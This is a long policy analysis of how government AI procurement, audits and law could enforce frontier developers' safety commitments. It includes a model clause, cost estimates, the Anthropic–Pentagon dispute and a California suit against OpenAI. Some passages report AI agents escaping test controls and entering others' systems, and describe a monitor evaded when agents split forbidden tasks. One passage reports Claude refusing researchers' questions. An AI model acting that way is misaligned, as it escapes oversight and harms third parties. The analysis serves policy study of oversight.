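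The clause already relies partly on independent checks, through the audit papers it accepts for subcontractors and the outside security assessment that FedRAMP authorisation has traditionally involved. But these checks cover how well a company protects information, so a developer could pass all of them even if its own agents ran unmonitored.

Under the right to suspend at any time, an official who learned that a developer had failed its Accord audit could apparently stop using the model that day, without first proving a breach. But the clause does not require the developer to tell the official about the audit, or the official to act on it.

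During the consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted this principle, which is sensible for a clause about data. A clause about developer safety needs to bind the company that trained the model, because only that company can change how it trains and tests.

### The Pentagon's certification scheme

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the nearest precedent for a purchasing condition backed by independent audit. It protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on contractors' computers.

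At first, the department largely relied on companies to vouch for their own compliance. Its contracts required companies with such information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined were not consistently meeting the requirements. From late 2020 contractors had to submit self-assessed scores, but the department still relied mostly on companies to assess themselves.

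CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Some companies at this level may still assess themselves, but those that handle the more sensitive, defence-related categories of information need a certificate from an authorised outside assessor every three years. Between certifications, a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. At Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, government assessors check further requirements.

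The department scheduled the change in phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second is set for 10 November 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline for meeting the same 110 requirements. It makes outside Level 2 certification a condition of award for the contracts that need it, although officials may postpone that condition for some of them.

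In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that a Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. These figures exclude the cost of meeting the requirements. The department expected roughly 77,000 companies to need outside certification eventually, but fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised in late 2025. With 100 firms and certificates that last three years, each firm would need to complete about 260 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

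A scheme for frontier AI would cover about six developers, and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more would be a minor expense for any of them. But AI auditors have nothing comparable to the 110 written requirements and established scoring method that CMMC assessors started with.

Two features of CMMC would work badly in an AI scheme. Contractors choose and pay their own assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. A frontier model sold to agencies in the same form as to other customers might well count as such a product, so an AI scheme with that exemption could miss the companies it was meant to cover.

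It is also too early to say whether outside certification has made contractors' data safer. The scheme shows that a large buyer can require audits in its contracts, though doing so may take most of a decade.

### Other buyers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two general AI memoranda in April 2025. One requires agencies to test and assess the AI they use for high-impact purposes, such as decisions about benefits. The other covers purchasing and calls for contract terms on data, portability and the protection of government information. Both make agencies responsible for most of the safety work, which focuses on how each agency uses a system.

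OMB's memorandum of 11 December 2025 on "unbiased AI" goes slightly further up the supply chain. According to the text quoted by Federal News Network, agencies should seek enough information to assess a vendor's risk management, including at the model level. But the purpose is to establish compliance with the neutrality principles, and agencies should not require vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

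European buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a community of public buyers updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The optional clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow human oversight. It also lets the buyer check compliance through an audit. This gives the buyer a better right to inspect than GSA's clause does, but the right mainly covers the system it bought.

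EU purchasing law makes a broader condition difficult. Contract requirements must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, which rules out demands about a company's general policies. A buyer could probably ask how the developer trained and tested the model it is buying, since training and testing are part of how the product was made. A demand to audit all of the company's unreleased models would be much harder to defend. The EU has less need for such a demand, because its AI Act already places safety duties directly on developers of the most capable models.

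California has come close to using its purchases in this way. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and civil rights violations. The order calls for self-attestation, which resembles the Pentagon's approach before CMMC. Illinois requires audits, but by law rather than through its contracts.

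### A model clause

The following clause combines an eligibility rule with a performance term, notices and suspension. The figures are illustrative. As in the earlier model clause, "covered model" means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

> 1. The contractor may offer or supply a covered model only while the company that trained it (the developer) has a current independent audit.
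> 2. The audit must test the developer's controls on training, testing and internal use against criteria that CAISI has published. It must reach at least AAL-2. The auditor must not have designed the controls, and must disclose all income from the developer in the past two years.
> 3. An audit is current for 12 months. It lapses earlier if the developer materially changes the model or a control that the conclusion depends on, unless the auditor confirms within 30 days that the conclusion still holds.
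> 4. The auditor will send CAISI the full report. The agency will receive the conclusion, the assurance level, every exclusion and every serious fault.
> 5. A serious fault is one that could let a model act outside its permissions without the developer noticing. The auditor decides whether a fault is serious, and CAISI may overrule a decision that a fault is not serious.
> 6. The developer will notify CAISI and the agency within 72 hours of learning of a serious fault. The agency will place no new orders for the model until the auditor confirms the repair. If the auditor has not done so within 90 days, the agency will suspend use.
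> 7. A contractor that is not the developer will provide the developer's signed promise to the agency to meet these terms. The contractor does not vouch for the developer's controls.
> 8. If no other supplier can do essential work, the head of the agency may waive paragraph 1 or a suspension for up to 180 days. The agency will publish the waiver, its reasons and any temporary safeguards. It will withhold 20% of each payment until the waiver ends.

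This clause needs a firmer basis than one official's preference, such as an executive order or a statute. According to Mondaq, the federal rules for commercial purchases are meant to keep contracts close to normal commercial terms, and an audit of the developer is not yet a normal term. CAISI has also not written the criteria the clause depends on, and there are almost no AAL-2 auditors, so an agency that adopted the clause now might get no valid bids. Until that changes, agencies could award points for the audit when scoring bids instead of requiring it.

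### The reseller

Suppose a reseller builds a document-search tool on a developer's model and offers it to a benefits agency. Under paragraph 7, the reseller gives the agency a promise signed by the developer and must stop supplying the model if the audit lapses. The reseller doesn't sign a statement about the developer's controls, such as its monitoring system, because it can't inspect them. This also protects it from the false-claims liability that such a statement could bring.

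If the developer refuses to sign, the reseller loses the sale through no fault of its own, though it finds out before spending money on performing the contract because paragraph 1 applies to offers. OMB's December memorandum acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a distributor depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The clause puts pressure on the developer only if it cares about losing the sale.

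The condition is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a reseller can download one without dealing with its developer, who may see no reason to pay for an audit. If these models were exempt, a developer that failed its audit could easily avoid the clause by publishing the weights and letting resellers supply the government. Without an exemption, agencies would lose access to some strong models that they could run on their own secure computers, a real loss for those that value keeping their data in-house. Having no exemption is probably still the better choice, since smaller open models fall below the computing threshold anyway.

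### The developer with a serious fault

On 1 March an auditor tells a developer that its monitor misses forbidden tasks when several agents split them up. The developer has until 4 March to notify CAISI and the agency. New orders stop, but staff who already use the model can continue. The developer then has until 30 May to repair the monitor and have the auditor test it again, which might take another 300 trials.

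This clause penalises developers for faults they leave unrepaired. Demanding a faultless report would be simpler, but it would give developers a strong reason to look for an auditor who finds nothing. Similarly, under CMMC, a company that scores at least 88 out of 110 can receive a conditional certificate and has 180 days to correct most kinds of shortfall.

The weak point is the word "serious", because an auditor who hopes to be hired again will be tempted to call a serious fault moderate. CAISI can overrule that rating only if it has the full report and someone who understands it.

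The developer will also object that its internal monitoring has nothing to do with a tool for searching benefits records, and for that tool it may be right. The clause uses the purchase to influence how the developer runs its whole business, a different aim from protecting the agency. The 90-day delay softens the objection, because the agency's existing work continues while the developer makes the repair.

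### The agency with one suitable supplier

Suppose the agency uses the model to find security holes in its own systems, and no other approved model does this well enough. If the developer misses the 30 May deadline, suspension could leave the agency more exposed than the fault does. If the clause allowed no exceptions, officials would probably ignore it or interpret "serious" so that the fault didn't qualify.

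Paragraph 8 lets agencies openly keep using a suspended model under a waiver. While the waiver lasts, the agency might keep the model off the internet and have a person approve each action. The agency still can't place new orders, because the waiver lifts the suspension but not the freeze in paragraph 6. The developer also goes without a fifth of its payments.

A developer that knows the agency can't leave will expect a waiver and may delay the repair. The agency's best protection is to make leaving easier before anything goes wrong. GSA's clause, though written for other reasons, helps by requiring contractors to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and by barring restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service. An agency that has also tested a second model on its own data can credibly threaten to switch. If it hasn't prepared to switch by the end of the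 first 180 days, it will need a second waiver, and the developer will see this in the published notice.

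## Estimating how much influence public purchasing has

A developer that dislikes a contract condition can turn down the contract, or accept the condition and break it, hoping that nobody notices. The condition's influence therefore depends on what the developer stands to lose.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back each new model until an auditor has tested its controls, and a government contract is its only reason to keep the promise. Four quantities matter:

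- *C*, the cost of keeping the promise
- *V*, the value of the government contract at risk
- *S*, the other sales that depend on the same promise
- *p*, the chance that someone finds a breach and the government acts on it

Breaking the promise saves the developer *C* but costs it *V* + *S* with probability *p*. The contract keeps the developer to its promise only if

*C* < *p*(*V* + *S*)

If, for illustration, an auditor finds half of all breaches and the agency acts on half of those, *p* is 0.25. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. With *V* at $200 million and *S* at zero, such a contract supports a promise that costs up to $50 million. The $200 million is a ceiling, not the amount the department has spent. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District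 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Even $50 million is probably too high, because a company that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a $200 million contract brings in $22 million of profit and justifies a promise costing up to $5.5 million. That estimate is too low, since an operating margin normally counts research as a cost even if the company would pay for it anyway, so the right figure is somewhere between $5.5 million and $50 million.

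The cost of an AAL-2 audit, $1 million or more, could fall under either limit, but the cost of a delayed release probably wouldn't. The same post gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a model by a month reduced that month's sales by 5% (an invented figure), the company would lose $280 million in revenue. A $200 million contract might therefore persuade a developer to pay for an audit, but not to postpone a launch because of the audit's findings.

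### The size of the contracts

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million about every 26 hours. Its prospectus reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of annual revenue. That share may leave out money from defence contractors that build Claude into their own products, which belongs under *S* in the model.

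The contracts matter even less to the largest signatories of the Accord. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. A $200 million contract spread over two years comes to roughly 0.03% of that each year.

Some federal deals pay developers almost nothing. In August and September 2025, GSA announced agreements under which agencies could get OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1, Google's for 47 cents and xAI's for 42 cents. With *p* at 0.25 and *S* at zero, a $1 contract supports a promise costing up to 25 cents.

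But companies that charge agencies $1 for their products presumably expect officials to get used to the product, agencies to pay full price later, and banks or hospitals to be reassured by the government's choice. If serving the agencies costs a developer $20 million a year, the developer must expect at least that much in later benefits. The nominal prices therefore suggest that *V* is tiny and that developers think *S* is worth having. They also weaken the government's bargaining position, because an official who has accepted a product for $1 can't easily demand an expensive audit with it.

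### When other customers copy the requirement

*S* grows if other customers adopt the government's condition. A bank lacks the access and staff to audit a frontier developer, but its contracts could easily require the developer to have the same audit that federal agencies require.

The table assumes that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level for two years, the length of the Pentagon agreement, for a total of about $134 billion. It keeps *p* at 0.25 and *V* at $200 million. The shares in the left-hand column are illustrative.

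| Share of sales to customers that copy the condition | *S* over two years | Most costly promise supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $50 million |
| 1% | $1.3 billion | $390 million |
| 5% | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | $13.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

If customers who account for 1% of sales adopted the same condition, they would add enough pressure to offset the $280 million cost of the delay. The government may therefore help most by setting a condition that other customers can copy, rather than through its own spending.

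But these customers can react only to a breach they hear about. Since the Accord lets companies keep audit reports private, a bank would learn of a failed audit only if the company or a journalist told it. If a government buyer also keeps the result private, *S* stays close to zero however many customers have copied the clause. Publishing the auditor's conclusion would cost very little and might increase the influence of public purchasing more than doubling the contract would.

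### Evidence from buildings and hiring

Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied this kind of copying in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private certification standard for green buildings, but did not apply the rule to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule, matching them on characteristics that included signs of residents' environmental preferences, such as how many bought a Toyota Prius.

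Private developers registered more LEED projects in the cities with a rule than in the matched cities. The increase was proportionally large, but few private developers were seeking certification at the time. More local architects and other building professionals also became accredited in LEED, and both effects appeared in neighbouring cities too. Simcoe and Toffel argue that public demand gave professionals a reason to learn the standard, which made it easier for private clients to use.

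Cities chose whether to adopt a rule, which weakens the study's evidence. A city whose developers were about to build greener offices anyway might have been more likely to adopt a rule. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, and the study's further statistical checks depend on their own assumptions.

The mechanism would be useful for frontier AI, which lacks auditors and agreed criteria. If agencies paid for both, other customers could use them too. But LEED already had published requirements when the cities adopted it, and a builder could follow them on one project and ignore them on the next. An AI developer asked to change how it monitors all its internal models cannot limit the change to one project, so it has more reason to resist.

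Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) looks at the suppliers themselves. For decades, an executive order required federal contractors to take active steps to recruit and promote members of under-represented groups. Miller used workforce reports from 1978 to 2004 to compare changes at workplaces that had just come under this requirement with changes at workplaces that became contractors later or never did.

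Five years after a workplace first became subject to the rule, the rule had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or four people in a workplace of 500. The share kept growing at a similar pace even after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that employers had improved how they screened applicants and had no reason to go back.

Firms choose when to seek federal work, and they may be changing in other ways at the same time. Miller's comparison of trends before and after helps with this, but it isn't a randomised experiment. The persistence may also not carry over to AI. An employer may keep better screening because it helps find good staff, but an AI developer could drop a monitor that slows down its engineers as soon as the contract ends. The government can also remove the condition itself, as President Trump did when he revoked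 the executive order in January 2025.

Both studies make it plausible that purchasing rules change how firms behave, even in work the contract doesn't cover, but neither examines a small group of companies for which the government is a minor customer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the clearest case of the US government using its buying power against a frontier developer, it demanded fewer limits on a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

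In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

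On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal supply chain risk designations under two statutes.

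#### The department's case

The department argued that commanders could not depend on a supplier that kept control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it's a serious practical objection, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to respond. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier the military depends on can't reserve control over lawful uses.

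Michael extended the argument to contractors in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that weapons developers are the department's supply chain, and that a model they are not allowed to use to develop weapons is therefore a risk to it.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with an operation because, once the department had installed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while similar limits were in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

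#### Two rulings

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest known position | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

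Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair process. She also ruled that the statute did not allow Hegseth to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then, the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access an installed model. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose its own AI supplier.

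The appeals court in Washington considered only the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, not malicious intent. The majority pointed to two events: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had described a potential operation as a violation of its terms. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

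The different definitions explain much of the split, but the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose researchers had met refusals, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She concluded that the company's public criticism had led to the penalties. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court concluded the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to its advocacy.

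Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on the full court's record since 2018, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors should treat the exclusion as an active requirement on covered defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing.

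### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract itself was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%. If "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, *S* would be ten times *V*.

Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, and no court has established the loss, but some direct evidence supports the estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. When the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation in April, it accepted that the company had documented "potentially significant financial losses" (quoted in The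 Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

Anthropic's total revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, and the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. Lin's first order, on 26 March, had also suspended the government-wide ban and the bar on contractors' unrelated business, so the largest threatened losses did not have time to develop.

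Most of *S* came from orders that went far beyond declining to buy. An agency that only chose another supplier would have put at risk the $200 million and perhaps some sales to customers who followed its example. The government threatened billions by ordering other companies not to deal with Anthropic, and the San Francisco court blocked those orders. A lawful safety condition would therefore put much less pressure on a developer than the Anthropic dispute might suggest.

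No purchasing decision in the dispute had an immediate effect comparable to that of the export restrictions the Commerce Department imposed the same year. In June, the department placed worldwide restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that the company kept both disabled for all customers until the restrictions were lifted, to make sure it complied.

### Buying looser limits

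The two prohibitions that Anthropic kept were voluntary safety commitments, and the government used a contract to press the company to abandon them. The pressure partly worked, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions on military use before refusing to drop these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's AI contracts. He told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

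The same model applies to this pressure. A developer gives up a limit if keeping it is worth less to the company than *p*(*V* + *S*), where *p* is now the chance that the buyer carries out its threat. That chance can be close to 1, because the buyer can see without an auditor whether the developer has accepted a term. If *p* is 1, *V* is $200 million and *S* is $2 billion, the threatened loss is $2.2 billion, or 44 times the $50 million behind the safety promise. Without *S*, the loss is still four times that amount. A government can therefore push harder to remove a written limit than to get an internal safeguard that it can't observe.

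Anthropic's refusal also shows that the model leaves out some of the reasons a developer might refuse. The company may have expected to win in court, or thought that by giving in it would lose staff and customers who valued the limits. It told the court that removing them would contradict its "deeply held values". A developer with such motives may keep a safety promise when the contract gives it no financial reason to, and may also refuse a buyer's demand when agreeing would be the better choice under the model.

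Government agencies also differ in what they want from developers. In May, while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, the company renegotiated its agreement to let CAISI test its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One agency could easily put a safety condition in its contract while another demanded fewer safeguards, and a developer would then have to decide which customer it could more easily do without.

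### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that turned one of the Pentagon's concerns, that a supplier could sabotage an AI system, into a general rule. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, agencies must ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that the military depends on. The rule does not settle whether a supplier may write limits on use into its contract.

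The rule makes sense for a unit that needs its software to work consistently. It could be harmful if a developer discovers that an installed model is acting outside its permissions, because the developer would have to ask before switching off or repairing the model. This matters most for services that developers run themselves, since Anthropic already could not alter the models installed on the Pentagon's systems. A contract could approve certain emergency repairs in advance and require the developer to notify the agency immediately.

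The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, and the White House notes that the Pentagon had reached agreements with eight companies in May. Using several suppliers reduces *V* for each one but can raise *p*, because an agency with alternatives is freer to act on a breach. Suppose one developer holds an $800 million contract and an auditor finds half its breaches, but the agency acts on only one in ten of those because it has no other supplier. Then *p* is 0.05, and with *S* at zero the contract supports a promise costing $40 million. If the agency splits the work equally among four developers and acts on eight in ten of the breaches that auditors find, *p* rises to 0.4. Each $200 million contract then supports a promise costing $80 million, twice as much as the single larger contract did. The gain disappears if the agency uses its choice of suppliers to favor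 whichever one sets the fewest limits.

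## Deciding what follows when a commitment is broken

Suppose that in January 2027 a signatory of the Accord announces that an independent auditor has tested the controls on all its frontier models, when the auditor tested only one of the five. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, so any penalty has to come from outside it.

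### From bad publicity to breach of a statute

| Consequence | Who can start it | What they must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad publicity | Anyone, such as a journalist or a former employee | Enough to convince readers |
| Exclusion from the group of signatories | Presumably the other signatories or the White House, as the Accord sets no procedure | Undefined |
| Loss of a public contract | The contracting agency | Usually that the supplier broke a term of the contract |
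| Liability for a false statement | Regulators, state attorneys general, investors or whistleblowers, depending on the law | That the statement was false or misleading and that it mattered; under some laws, also that the company knew |
| Breach of a statute | Usually an attorney general or a regulator | That the company did not do what the statute requires |

The table runs from weakest to strongest in legal force, but a formal penalty can still be small. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company could easily lose more than that from a week of bad publicity.

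Only someone who knows the facts can publicize a broken commitment. If the auditor's report is kept private, a false announcement will probably stand until the auditor or an employee speaks up.

Expulsion is a weak threat because the signatories have given membership little value. An expelled company would be in the same position as Microsoft, which never joined. Expulsion could also create legal trouble for the companies that remain. Crowell & Moring warn that setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If five companies voted out a competitor, they would give such plaintiffs another argument. Expulsion would matter more if only members could win certain contracts.

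A supplier can lose a contract only for breaking one of its terms, and no known federal contract has a term about the Accord. The law on false statements is therefore the main way to attach a legal consequence to breaking a voluntary promise.

### Broken promises and false statements

A company that breaks a commitment may still have been honest when making it. The Accord consists mostly of statements about what companies should do or are committed to doing. To show that such a statement was false in September, an opponent would often need evidence that the company never meant to follow through or had no reasonable basis for making the statement.

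The January announcement is much easier to challenge legally, because it describes something that has already happened and the auditor's records would show whether it is true. The companies' legal exposure will therefore grow as they start reporting on their compliance with the Accord.

#### Consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

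The FTC has enforced voluntary pledges before. Under the Safe Harbor programme, which ran from 2000 to 2015, American companies could publicly promise to handle European customers' data according to agreed privacy principles. No company had to join, but the FTC treated false claims of membership as deception and brought dozens of cases. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order, which can be very expensive to break. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

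In the Accord, the companies wrote that the steps will "give each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. That sentence would help the FTC because the companies would find it hard to argue later that they weren't addressing consumers.

The rest of the wording mostly helps the companies. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This freedom would also protect them in court, since a company that decides what "as intended" means can hardly misstate it. The International Center for Law & Economics made a related argument when it concluded that the FTC may lack a viable case in its plans to police the accuracy of chatbots. Liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission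 or promise, and the major AI providers' statements may not amount to one. That analysis wasn't about safety pledges, but the objection applies to most of the Accord.

It applies less to two statements. The first, the commitment that models will not hack, is definite, though a single break-in might show only that the company failed, not that it misled anyone about its precautions. The second is OpenAI's November post, which restates the Accord more firmly than the original. ITPro quotes the post as describing the Accord as the place "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". If OpenAI stopped the assessments and left that sentence online, the FTC would have a reasonable case.

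The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the agency had confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation. In mid-October the FTC sent both companies formal demands for information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency has not published the demands, but an anonymous source told Axios that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

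False claims about audits are also the kind of conduct the FTC still pursues. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still acts against companies that make false statements about them.

#### Investors

Securities law forbids materially misleading statements to people who buy or sell a company's shares. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have public shareholders, and Anthropic has had them since November. In an ordinary fraud suit, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, that the investors relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't need to show reliance or loss, and can bring some cases for negligence alone.

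The SEC's case against Boeing is a precedent for penalizing a company over its statements about safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing said publicly that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

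Courts routinely dismiss investors' claims over general statements of good intentions, and would probably treat "robust internal controls" as one. The word "believe" protects a company less than it seems to, although one critic of the Accord considers it unenforceable. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a statement of belief can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold the belief, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. An internal email that called the Accord's controls pointless could therefore help an investor's claim, but the investor would have to obtain it and show that the company's statement affected the share price.

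The company would be in a much worse position if the announcement about five tested models appeared in the documents for a share offering, because buyers in the offering would not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

#### The government as a customer

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, currently about $14,000 to $29,000. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can start the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This reward makes the law well suited to hidden safety failures, because it gives engineers who know which models the auditor tested a financial reason to report a false statement.

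Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The settlement established no liability.

The Accord alone doesn't create this risk, however definite its wording, because the companies did not sign it to get paid. An agency would first have to make the audit a condition of a contract. If the developer then signed the model clause proposed earlier and submitted invoices, that could tie its commitment to payment.

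The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full while knowing that a supplier has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that learns of a missing audit and keeps paying without objection may therefore weaken any later case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

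California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The conduct in question began before the Accord existed, so the case tests OpenAI's earlier statements about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

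California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. To win the claim about OpenAI's assurances, the attorney general has to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive or that anyone lost money.

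The nuisance claim does not depend on a false statement. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangered many people, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. Californian cities and counties used the same theory against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. But lead paint was physically present in homes, and a court may hesitate to treat the risk of future cyber-attacks the same way.

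No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading or its testing unlawful. OpenAI does not dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it has called the attack a "warning shot". Bonta also described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these were not 80 confirmed cyber-attacks, and that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

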